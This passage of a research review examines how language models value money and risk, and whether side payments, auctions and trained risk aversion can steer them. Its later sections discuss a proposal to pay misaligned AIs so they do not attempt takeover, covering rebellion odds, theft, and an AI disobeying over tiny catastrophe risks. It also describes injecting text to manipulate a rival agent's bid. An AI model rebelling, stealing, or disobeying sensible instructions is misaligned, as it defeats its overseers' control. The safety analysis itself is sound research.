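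Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if none lands heads. The average payoff is then $21, with $1 coming from each of the 20 tosses and $1 from the case with no heads. Most of the models bid exactly $21. At a temperature of 0.7, the researchers classified 26 of the 28 models as following the mathematical limit, a category that also includes infinite and impossible bids.

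But the limited game is worse than the original, because it pays the same if heads comes within 20 tosses and less if it comes later. An agent that prefers more money to less can't value it more highly than the original, whatever its wealth or attitude to risk. At least half of the models bid $10 or less for the original game, so at least twelve must have bid more for the limited game than for the original.

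Huang and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that the models have learned that sensible answers to such questions are small numbers, while the unfamiliar version makes them calculate. Asking for the average payoff first didn't remove the low bids in the original game, and 23 of the 28 models still gave a finite answer.

Another version gave each model $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price per play. Around half the models bid $100 per play, the most they could afford. A player who bid that much would come out ahead less than 2% of the time.

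Huang and colleagues also told the models that they had either $100 or $10,000 and asked them to price the original game. Few experiments vary a model's own stated wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility over total wealth would bid about $8 with $100 and $14 with $10,000. Only five models raised their bids moderately, as the researchers think humans would. Ten hardly responded or responded inconsistently, and 13 bid at an extreme, usually everything they had.

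These results can't show whether the models have wealth effects. A risk-neutral agent with quasilinear preferences would also bid its entire budget for a game with an infinite average payoff, so its bid would rise with its wealth even though its valuation didn't. Asking for the price of a mug would avoid this problem, because a mug is worth much less than $100.

Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt left 65% of the models' response patterns unchanged at a temperature of 0. Huang and colleagues didn't give the altered games to people. Their standard for a human response comes from earlier research, so the evidence that bids contradict each other is stronger than the evidence that people would behave differently.

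### How stable people are

People's risk attitudes are hard to measure too. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents to estimate reliability, the share of the differences between people's answers that isn't random error. Reliability was 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks and 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things. It was only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as choices between lotteries, which are the closest counterpart to most experiments on models.

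Different measures of risk preference also agreed poorly with one another. Many measures used on people fall short of the standards researchers usually set, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives as a correlation of at least 0.8 between repeated tests and 0.5 between measures of the same thing.

Unreliable human answers are also a problem when a model acts for a person. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) estimates the reliability of a single survey answer about risk tolerance at 0.47. If the rest of the variation in answers is noise, an adviser should treat somebody who answers two steps above the average as only about one step above it. The models tested changed their financial advice too much when the same person's answer changed. In one version of the analysis, the changes were 2.0 to 2.7 times as large as a benchmark that allowed for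 the noise. A different answer can also reflect a real change in attitude, for example after a loss of income, and advice should follow such changes.

The human reliability figures aren't directly comparable with the shifts in tokens or in γ, because reliability depends on how much the people in a sample differ. If every model valued a gamble at 9.5 tokens every time, each would be perfectly stable, but a reliability score would have no differences between them to measure.

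Comparing models with humans is only partly reassuring for side payments. A model's price may be no more sensitive to wording than that of the person it represents, but the other party can easily try hundreds of wordings on a copy of the model and use the one that gets them the best price. That would be much harder to do with a person.

### Rankings that hold across tasks

The best evidence that risk attitude is a stable trait comes from comparing the same models in different situations. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people steer a drone through wind, assign urgency levels to patients and invest a portfolio. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how boldly they acted at each level of danger. This distinguishes a model that misjudges a risk from one that is willing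 to take it.

Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33.

Leaving out one of the six models after seeing the results can't explain why the other five rank in the same order in all three tasks, though such omissions are normally suspicious. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so if the tasks were unrelated, the chance of the same order in all three would be 1 in 14,400. Allowing for any of the six models to be the one left out raises that chance to at most about 1 in 2,400.

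The models also differed in how much their responses varied when nothing had changed. At similar levels of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. Qwen3-Max's ratings of danger in identical drone tasks varied by about half their average.

A stable ranking of models does not show that each model would put a stable price on a gamble. Sun and colleagues found that the models' thresholds for action changed from task to task, and their boldness score can't be converted into a certainty equivalent. They also found that the models were closer together than the people were, so small shifts could easily reorder a larger group of models.

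### New versions and repeated measurements

A new version can change a model's risk attitude as much as a new wording can. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, the certainty equivalent of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 8.97 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 for GPT-5.4 nano. For the mid-sized models, it rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, a shift from clear caution to slight risk-seeking. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk-neutral.

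No published study appears to have measured one fixed model's risk attitude and measured it again months later. The closest evidence comes from a personality study cited in *From Prompts to Constructs*, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo took a questionnaire every two weeks for about four months. Its scores stayed stable even though OpenAI changed the version during that time, but prompts that assigned it a character could still shift them.

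## Whether rewards and payments change what models do

In most experiments so far, a model says what it would choose or pay, and nothing happens afterwards. For a side payment to work, it must also change the model's behaviour. The most direct test is to offer models outcomes they rank highly and see whether they work harder to get them.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman ran this test in June 2026 and reported it in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The seven models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were numbers of people of a given religion or nationality saved from death, numbers of animals saved, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left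 out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text was selected as the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the offers. They judged each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

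Zhou and Ackerman ran several other comparisons in the same way. The table shows how often the first version won, leaving out ties:

| | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Demand for maximum effort against none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
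| Harmful outcome against none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row's total is 48.7% to 53.6%, so the offers had little or no effect. The judges called a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, which makes the difference across all pairs even smaller. The high-ranked outcome showed a reliable advantage in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the demand for effort showed one in 25.

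Better offers didn't help either. Each additional unit of fitted utility between the two outcomes multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the excess came from the policies, where models seem to have written worse texts for those they opposed. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

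### Whether the models could have done better

Zhou and Ackerman report that high-ranked outcomes produced no better texts in the effort experiment than the standard offer of funding for a children's hospital. Texts written for the high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the comparisons. They argue that this wasn't because the models were already doing their best, since texts written under a demand for effort easily beat those written for the same standard offer.

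That reply is good but not conclusive, because a demand for effort also gives the model information about what to write. The demand made the essays about 17 words longer and the failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. A model strongly motivated to win might still have lacked the information that extra length would help. But the demand also improved the fluency of translations and the depth of arguments, so length doesn't explain all of its effect.

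Another possibility is that effort has no downside for a model. A person who dislikes work will do more of it to save 1,000 lives than to save one. Without that downside, an agent would do its best in both cases, so comparing the two offers would show no difference even if the agent cared about both outcomes. But such an agent should do worse when nothing is at stake, and these models' texts were no better with 1,000 lives at stake than in a competition with no stated outcome.

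The models may also not have believed the offer, since no sponsor existed and a capable model could guess that. Zhou and Ackerman point out that harmful outcomes, such as research into biological weapons, lowered the quality of the texts even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. This is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because safety training may make a model write worse, or refuse, whenever a prompt mentions bioweapons, whether or not it believes the funding is real. Ackerman has added that the models' written reasoning rarely expresses suspicion. A test with offers that researchers had kept in the past would be more convincing.

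All the rewards in the experiment went to people, animals or a political cause, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to $1,000 of its own. But it removes the main reason to expect a response, which was that fitted utilities describe something the model wants. Anyone hoping to buy an AI system's cooperation would need separate evidence that the payment matters to it.

But side payments often require less than this experiment tested. In the maintenance example, Group B only has to agree to Monday to get its $60; it doesn't have to work harder. Agreeing is a choice between two packages, much like the choices that the fitted utilities predicted well. The null result is therefore a greater problem for payments that reward effort than for payments that reward agreement. It would also matter for agreement if the model then had to carry out what it agreed to and nobody could check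 how well it did so.

### Choices, refusals and stated principles

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between choosing and performing. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model can give advice or refuse a request using the same ranking it uses in a forced choice, but the ranking would have to affect hundreds of small decisions about words to improve an essay.

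A model's choices can differ from what it says about itself. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models to endorse or reject general principles, then gave them concrete choices to which those principles applied. They asked about each of 23 principles in ten wordings and compared how often the model endorsed the principle with how often it chose accordingly.

The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, it was 47 points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini. On one risk question, GPT-4.1 had a difference of 100 points, which means it always favoured one principle in general but always chose by the other.

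Some of these differences are sensible, however. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of the matching scenarios, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting two other people. A model can accept the first trade and reject the second without contradicting itself. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter or Kate and is asked which of two people it likes. An honest answer about people in general doesn't commit the model to either choice.

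Gu and colleagues call the models' choices revealed preferences, but the choices are answers to hypothetical questions. Economists usually reserve the term for choices with consequences, such as purchases. The study shows that a model's general statements are a poor guide to its specific answers, which is a reason to ask a model for prices in the situation where it will have to pay them. The study can't show whether the specific answers would change if real money were involved.

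### Bidding a value that the prompt assigns

In the usual auction experiment, the prompt assigns each model a value for an item, and the model's profit is that value minus the price it pays. The assigned preferences, which are quasilinear by construction, replace the model's own. The experiment shows whether models act on assigned preferences, but it can't show whether they would value money this way by themselves.

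In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, updated September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues had five models bid against copies of themselves in groups of three. They gave each bidder a random value between 0 and 49 and prompted each model to maximise its expected profit. In a second-price auction, the best bid is the value itself. In a first-price auction with three risk-neutral bidders, theory predicts a bid of two thirds of the value.

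The table gives the average size of the errors as a percentage of the average predicted bid. The human figures are reconstructed from the summary statistics of earlier experiments.

| | Error, second-price | Usual direction | Error, first-price | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | too low | 27.6% | too high |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | too high | 24.1% | too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | too low | 27.1% | too high |
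| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | – | 0.1% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | too low | 38.2% | too low |
| People | 5.6% | too high | 24.8% | too high |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly as the theory predicts in both auctions. The three larger models without such reasoning bid fairly close to their values in the second-price auction, and their errors there had little effect on their expected profit. If the other two bidders are truthful, a bid 9% below value lowers expected profit by about 2%, because it changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between the bid and the value.

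Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found a sharper difference between two models from one family. Three bidders in a second-price auction valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. As the bidder with the highest value, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. With both models, the highest-value bidder always won, as it should have.

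Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of truthfulness doesn't automatically carry over to the models that use it. They are right, but the errors in this test did no harm. Any bid above 65 wins the item at the same price, so the smaller model would have earned nothing more by bidding 90. The winner's margin of 25 also made this an easy case. The published results don't describe the losing bids, which matter more to the other parties because the highest losing bid sets the price.

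### Risk aversion in the first-price auction

Overbidding in first-price auctions is what risk aversion would produce, and the size of the effect can be converted into a coefficient. If the two rivals bid a fixed share of values that are spread evenly from zero upwards, the chance of beating both with a bid b is proportional to b². A bidder with value v and CRRA utility over its profit therefore chooses b to maximise

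(v − b)^(1−γ) × b², which gives b = 2v / (3 − γ)

A γ of 0 gives the risk-neutral bid of two thirds of the value. If all of GPT-4o's errors were overbids, it would bid about 85% of its value, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.65. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Claude, Gemini and the human sample.

The formula also rules out the explanation that a model bids high because it expects its rivals to bid high. The best bid doesn't depend on what share of their values the rivals bid, so a risk-neutral bidder should still bid two thirds of its value against rivals who bid 85% of theirs. A risk-neutral bidder who bids 85% instead gives up about 27% of its expected profit.

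However, I wouldn't read a γ of 0.6 as a measurement of how these models value money. The prompt told them to maximise expected profit, so a risk-averse bid would be a failure to follow instructions. A model that can't solve for the best bid might also bid a little below its value for the item. Adding bidders would help distinguish this habit from risk aversion. With ten bidders, an agent with a γ of 0.6 should bid about 96% of its value, while a model that always takes off 15% would still bid 85%. Shah and colleagues used three bidders in all their main experiments.

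### Telling a model to take risks

Explicit instructions about risk do change behaviour, though not equally in both directions. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet act as sellers in second-price auctions. In each of 60 rounds, the seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which it would not sell. A high reserve can raise the price but risks losing the sale. Instructions to seek risk raised the models' reserves, while instructions to avoid risk left them close to their levels without any instruction.

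Feng and colleagues infer that the models are cautious by default, and the theory of reserve prices supports this inference. Buyers' values came from one of two distributions, with averages of 25 and 75. A risk-neutral seller should set a reserve of about 42 for the first and 63 for the second, regardless of the number of bidders. The models' average reserves were between 16 and 23, compared with 27 for people.

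Some of this looks more like a mistake than caution. When there was only one bidder, GPT-4o set an average reserve of about 2. With no second bid to raise the price, the seller receives only its reserve, so GPT-4o was offering the item for almost nothing. With the higher distribution of values, a reserve of 30 would still have sold the item 97% of the time. The models nevertheless earned slightly more than people overall, because with several bidders the second-highest bid usually sets the price, so a low reserve loses little revenue.

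In a second task, the models decided how many newspapers to order before they knew the demand. Here the instructions worked in both directions, as models ordered more when told to seek risk and fewer when told to avoid it. Since a sentence in the prompt can change a model's risk attitude this easily, that attitude depends at least partly on the prompt.

### Bargaining and dividing goods

Auctions have fixed rules for who pays whom, but in bargaining the parties have to work out the compensation themselves. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this without money, by having two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, the first agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the second agent has the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally gives the pair a total of 300. If each agent takes all of the good it values more and compensates the other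 with the good it values less, the total is 400.

The two Llama models reached agreement in at least 90% of free conversations, but their deals achieved only about 75% of the best possible total, roughly what an equal split would give. Requiring structured offers raised Llama 4 Scout's figure to about 83%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 76% and 78%. Scout therefore achieved perhaps a third of the possible gains over an equal split, and Llama 3.1 8B achieved hardly any.

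The ultimatum game is the simplest bargain that involves a transfer of money. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. According to Albayaydh and Zhao's review of earlier studies, language models often reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. In the maintenance example, Group B's model might therefore refuse $55 for a night it values at $50, because Group A would gain $25 from the deal and B only $5. So the smallest payment that compensates a party may not be enough to get its agreement.

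The review also cites Davidson and colleagues (2024), who reported an opposite failure in which models often accepted offers worse than an available alternative. A designer can't correct both failures just by raising or lowering the payments.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as outside planners and find the fairest division of several indivisible goods among a few people. Some tasks also included a sum of money to hand out. The prompts gave each person's value for each good. The researchers scored each person's result as the value of their goods plus their money, which is the quasilinear formula.

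One of their examples without money shows why money helps. The first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If each good goes to whoever values it most, the first person gets 80 and the second gets 40. If a planner also had 40 in cash, giving it all to the second person would leave both with 80, without moving any good to someone who values it less.

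People given problems of this kind often used the money to reduce inequality. Of the four models, only GPT-4o did so much, while the others mostly aimed for a high total. This may reflect difficulty in constructing a good division more than the models' values, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like GPT-4o, consistently chose the most equal division when it could pick from a list. Hosseini and Khanna also found that all four models' answers changed when the prompt made them one of the recipients, while the same change didn't significantly affect people's answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do the arithmetic better.

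### The argument that VCG must fail

All of these experiments give the model a fixed set of values. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that language models lack fixed values and that VCG therefore can't work for them. The same model may prefer Monday to Tuesday with one prompt and Tuesday to Monday with another. According to Guo's theorem, if agents' preferences depend on the prompt in this way, then for any payment rule, some assignment of prompts makes honest reporting no longer a dominant strategy.

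In the proof, Guo considers an agent whose actual prompt makes it prefer a to b, but which reports the values it would have had under another prompt that makes it prefer b. Guo calculates the payments for the honest and the false report and finds that the other agents' values can be chosen so that the lie is profitable.

Guo's payment formula has a reversed sign. It takes the others' total value with the agent present and subtracts their total without it, while VCG does the opposite. An agent that harms the others therefore receives money under Guo's formula instead of paying.

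Suppose Group A's model, with its actual prompt, values Monday at $10 more than Tuesday, and Group B values Monday at $30 more. With a different prompt, A's model would value Tuesday at $50 more. If it reports its actual values, Monday wins and A pays nothing, because B also prefers Monday. If it reports the other prompt's values, Tuesday wins by $50 to $30. Under the real VCG rule, A then pays $30 for a night it values at $10 less, so the false report costs A $40. Under Guo's formula, A would receive $30, for a net gain of $20.

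The same holds in general. Let v be the agent's true values and w the total of the other agents' reported values. The part of the payment that depends on what the others would have had without the agent is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

honest payoff − dishonest payoff = [v(a) + w(a)] − [v(b) + w(b)]

VCG chose a after the honest report because a had the higher total, so this difference can't be negative. The lie is therefore never profitable, and the theorem fails. The standard guarantee already covers every set of values an agent might have, including those each prompt produces. Once the prompt is fixed, the agent has one set of values and can do no better than to report it.

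Guo accepts that VCG may work tolerably with many ordinary prompts and that the theorem is only that a bad case exists. But the proof doesn't establish that such a case exists.

### What prompt-dependence does damage

A preference that changes with the prompt can still cause problems even when the model reports it honestly. A model might report under one prompt that Monday is worth $80, pay $50 for it, and then continue under another prompt that makes Monday worth only $10. By its later values, the agent is $40 worse off. VCG also doesn't specify which prompt's values should count towards the total, so the "best" outcome depends on who wrote the prompt.

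Manipulation by others is probably more serious. VCG removes an agent's reason to lie about its own values, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing another agent's report. In the original maintenance example, A values Monday at $80 and B values Tuesday at $50. If B can lower A's report to $40 by inserting a sentence into the text A's model reads, Tuesday wins, and B pays $40 for a night worth $50 to it. This attack is possible only if the model's report depends on its prompt and a rival has access to that prompt.

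VCG has a separate problem when the possible outcomes are pieces of text. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) concerns advertisers who bid to influence a language model's reply. VCG would have to find the reply with the highest total value among all possible replies, which isn't feasible, and it no longer guarantees truthfulness if it selects a slightly worse one. This problem arises even if every advertiser has stable preferences.

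### When a principal supplies the values

Most of the difficulty disappears if the model only reports on someone else's behalf. Suppose a company writes a prompt that lists what each outcome is worth to it, and the company keeps the gains and makes the payments. The true values are then the company's, and changing the prompt doesn't change them. If the company has quasilinear preferences, honest reporting is its dominant strategy, so it should tell the model to report honestly, though the model may still fail to do so accurately.

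If the model's report for each outcome is within e dollars of the company's true value, VCG may choose the wrong outcome, but the company loses at most 2e compared with a perfect report. This is because the company's payoff equals the true total value of the chosen outcome minus an amount that its own report can't affect. The errors can make an outcome look at most e better than it is, and a rival outcome at most e worse. With errors of up to $18, for example, the company loses at most $36 in any one decision. Other parties can also lose, because the company's report affects what they pay.

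The auction results suggest that when the prompt states the values as numbers, e can be very small for a capable model and large for a weak one. It will usually be larger when the model has to work out the values from a description, as in Ford and colleagues' flight and hotel experiments. Even with the goal of maximising total profit, the sellers in Feng and colleagues' experiment set reserve prices far below the risk-neutral level.

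The form of the mechanism can reduce such errors. Guo recommends mechanisms that are obviously strategy-proof, which means that at every step, the worst result of playing honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. An ascending clock auction has this property. The price rises until one bidder is left, and each bidder only decides whether to stay. While the price is below what the item is worth to a bidder, the worst result of staying is getting nothing, which is also the result of quitting. This recommendation doesn't depend on the faulty theorem.

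Shah and colleagues found that the clock does reduce error. When bidders' values tended to rise and fall together, GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to 0.8% with a clock, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 9.6% to 5.7%. Even describing the sealed bid as an automatic exit price on an imaginary clock made GPT-4o and Claude more truthful, although the rules were the same. This description didn't help Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already close to truthful.

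GPT-5-mini produced no usable bids in the clock auction. It stated the best strategy instead of choosing whether to stay or leave at each price. Asking once for a maximum price would work better for a model like this.

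## Training models to a chosen risk attitude

A prompt can make a model bolder or more cautious, but another prompt can undo the change. A developer who wants a lasting risk attitude has to train it into the model. Developers have already changed models' risk attitudes by accident, and researchers have begun to do it deliberately. Their results show how much a measured coefficient depends on a model's training, and whether a designer could train agents to have a particular utility curve.

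### Caution as a by-product

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) asked 50 models to describe their attitude to risk and answer investment questions, then compared the answers with the models' ethics scores. A 10% higher ethics score went with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk, equivalent to putting $46 to $49 of a $100 budget into a risky project instead of $50. The researchers conclude that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse. The added caution persisted when the prompt changed, and it affected the models' economic forecasts.

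The newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested are mostly closer to risk-neutral than older ones. If safety training alone determined risk attitude, newer models should be more cautious, assuming they have had more of it. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are exceptions to this trend, so the researchers argue that scale alone can't explain it. They worry that models are moving towards two extremes, with some refusing too much and others maximising expected value whatever the context. One possible explanation is that safety training adds caution while training in mathematics and reasoning teaches models to calculate averages, and developers combine the two in different proportions.

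### Prompts, examples and steering

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares pre-trained models, which have learned only to continue text; instruction-tuned models, which have also learned from examples of requests with good answers; and aligned models, which have been trained further on people's ratings of their answers. The instruction-tuned models' choices fitted some standard utility formulas, while the other models' choices fitted them less well. A risk coefficient can therefore describe a model well at one stage of training and poorly at an earlier or later one.

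The researchers also tried several ways of changing a model's risk attitude. Prompts moved it in the intended direction but not to a chosen value, and examples in the prompt had unstable effects. Further training worked best, consistent with Buchanan and Foster's success in training a small Llama model to chosen coefficients.

Another method, activation steering, works on the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A researcher runs the model on pairs of texts that differ mainly in how cautious they are, and averages the differences between their activations at one layer. The result is a direction v. While the model answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

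h′ = h + c × v

The model's weights stay the same, and the researcher can change c at any time. But the same push applies to every question, so a value of c that stops a model from taking bad gambles may also stop it from taking good ones. The method also doesn't relate c to any coefficient of risk aversion, so the researcher has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

### The case for cautious AIs

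In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources as a safety measure. They imagine a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) that believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral about resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying.

A CARA agent is far cheaper. Its utility can be written on a scale from 0 for no resources to 1 for unlimited resources:

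u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Let p be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and q the chance that the AI will actually receive its payment x if it cooperates. A failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing. The AI cooperates if q × (1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than p, which means that

x > (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p))

With α at 0.01 per dollar, p at 50% and q at 51%, a little over $393 is enough. Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394 and calculate that it equals a wage of about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future money at 10% a year.

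| The AI's estimate of its chance of being paid | Payment needed to prevent a rebellion with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | no sum is enough |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 90% | $81 |
| 100% | $69 |

Raising the AI's trust from 51% to 60% halves the payment needed, while at 50% even offering it the whole universe would not be enough. An AI with savings may not need a further payment. If it already has $70 and would lose it in a failed rebellion, keeping the money gives it a utility of 0.503, just above the 0.5 it expects from rebelling.

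Thornley and MacAskill prefer constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to other kinds of risk aversion because a CARA agent's utility has a ceiling, so there isn't always a prize large enough to outweigh a payment. The agent's wealth also doesn't affect its choices, so it won't take more risks as it gets richer, and trainers can work out the right choice in any gamble without knowing what the agent believes it owns or expects to earn.

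The risk-aversion coefficient, α, must not be too high. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates when α is 0.01 but steals when α is above about 0.07. Much lower coefficients could still work. At 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about $1,000 gambles, and its cooperation costs about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a very capable AI's labour would be worth more than that.

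People might therefore still be able to afford the cooperation of a model that looks risk-neutral in a $100 gamble. The four frontier models whose discounts grew with the stakes in Mikaelson and colleagues' dollar experiment are examples. If each were a CARA agent with the coefficient that fits its discount at $10 million, a 51% chance of receiving between about $17 million (Claude Sonnet 5) and $60 million (GPT-5.6 Sol) would be enough to secure its cooperation. But their choices at smaller stakes don't fit CARA, and the payment needed depends on the shape of the utility curve beyond $10 million. CRRA with a γ of 0.6 fits GPT-5.6 Sol's discount at $10 million equally well, but CRRA utility with that γ has no upper bound, so a large enough prize would outweigh any payment.

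### What is left after the first $1,000

With α at 0.01, a CARA agent gets nearly all the utility it can ever get from its first few hundred dollars:

| Dollars | Share of the utility range above zero |
|---|---|
| The first $100 | 0.632 |
| $100 to $200 | 0.233 |
| $200 to $500 | 0.129 |
| $500 to $1,000 | 0.007 |
| Everything beyond $1,000 | 0.00005 |

Thornley and MacAskill argue that payments need not motivate a risk-averse agent less as it gets richer, because the gaps between utilities describe only its choices between gambles. A dollar adds more utility at $10 than at $1,000, so the agent prefers even odds of $11 or $1,000 to even odds of $10 or $1,001. This doesn't imply that the agent will work less hard for a dollar once it has $1,000. Rich people often work less hard for a dollar because they also care about effort, but Thornley and MacAskill think developers could train AIs to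 work equally hard for it at any level of wealth.

Whether payments keep working as the AI gets richer depends on how money combines with the other things it cares about, which can't be inferred from its choices between money gambles. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, the AI wants only paperclips and every dollar buys one. It needs exactly $50 to accept an outcome that leaves it with 50 fewer paperclips, whether it has nothing or $1 million, so side payments keep working.

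Suppose the AI's utility is the sum of this curve for money and a separate term for something money can't buy, and an outcome would lower the second term by 0.1. If the AI has no money, it accepts the outcome for $11. With $100 it needs $32, and with $200 it needs $134. Once it has more than about $230, no payment is enough, because any amount of extra money would add less than 0.1 to its utility.

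Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying AIs tens or even thousands of times the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may deserve fair pay. But once an agent like this has $394, no additional sum can compensate it for anything it dislikes by more than 0.02 units of utility.

### Objections to the proposal

Payment can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain its rebellion would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept this. Their proposal is meant for weaker AIs, or for the same AI earlier in its training, when any apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test. Developers could pay such AIs to reveal their real goals or to do research that makes later systems safer.

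If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, criminals or other AIs might buy it too. But a CARA agent cares more about whether it will be paid than about how much. If it thinks its developers have a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying, no sum from the outsider can win it over. For the same reason, though, developers can't outbid an outsider whom the AI trusts more.

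In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader objected that rewarding AIs for reporting their own misalignment gives them a reason to become misaligned. The reply was that developers would pay the AI first, for example by giving it $1,000 to spend on anything it wants, and then learn its goals from what it buys. This depends on the AI believing that the money is real, which models in experiments so far have had good reason to doubt.

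The objection about catastrophes is harder to answer. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 would turn down any prize, however large, that came with a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. If it had the same risk attitude towards human welfare, it might disobey a sensible instruction because of a tiny risk of catastrophe. Payment helps if the AI could use the money to reduce the harm from a catastrophe. If an AI is 90% sure that it would receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it would tolerate an instruction that makes the catastrophe about ten times as likely. But some instructions could make a very small risk a thousand times larger, and the AI would then need to be 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its pay. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

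An intelligent AI might also decide that it is foolish to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that this preference seems unwise but argue that it is consistent. Nobody can exploit it with a series of trades, and a CARA agent that rejects a gamble once also rejects any number of independent repetitions. So the AI wouldn't have the usual reasons to abandon the preference. Ordinary training may be a bigger threat to this risk attitude than reflection, because the newest models already tend to choose by expected value, and training for caution has to overcome that tendency.

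### Training on $100, testing on 10^77

Developers can't safely offer an AI the chance to take over the world and then correct its choice. They can only train it on small gambles and hope that it stays cautious when the stakes are enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caution carries over in this way, using hypothetical prizes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to choose as a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it sums such as $2.6 × 10^77. The prompt explained that such figures stand for correspondingly vast resources. (Thornley is a co-author of both this study and the one by Dhoot and colleagues.)

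The researchers compared several methods. In the simplest, the model learned from worked answers that calculate the CARA agent's choice. In tie training, some of the questions had two or three equally good options. Preference training taught the model to favour the CARA agent's answer over a risk-neutral agent's. They also tried activation steering.

| Method | Share of cautious choices at astronomical stakes |
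|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Preference pairs | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

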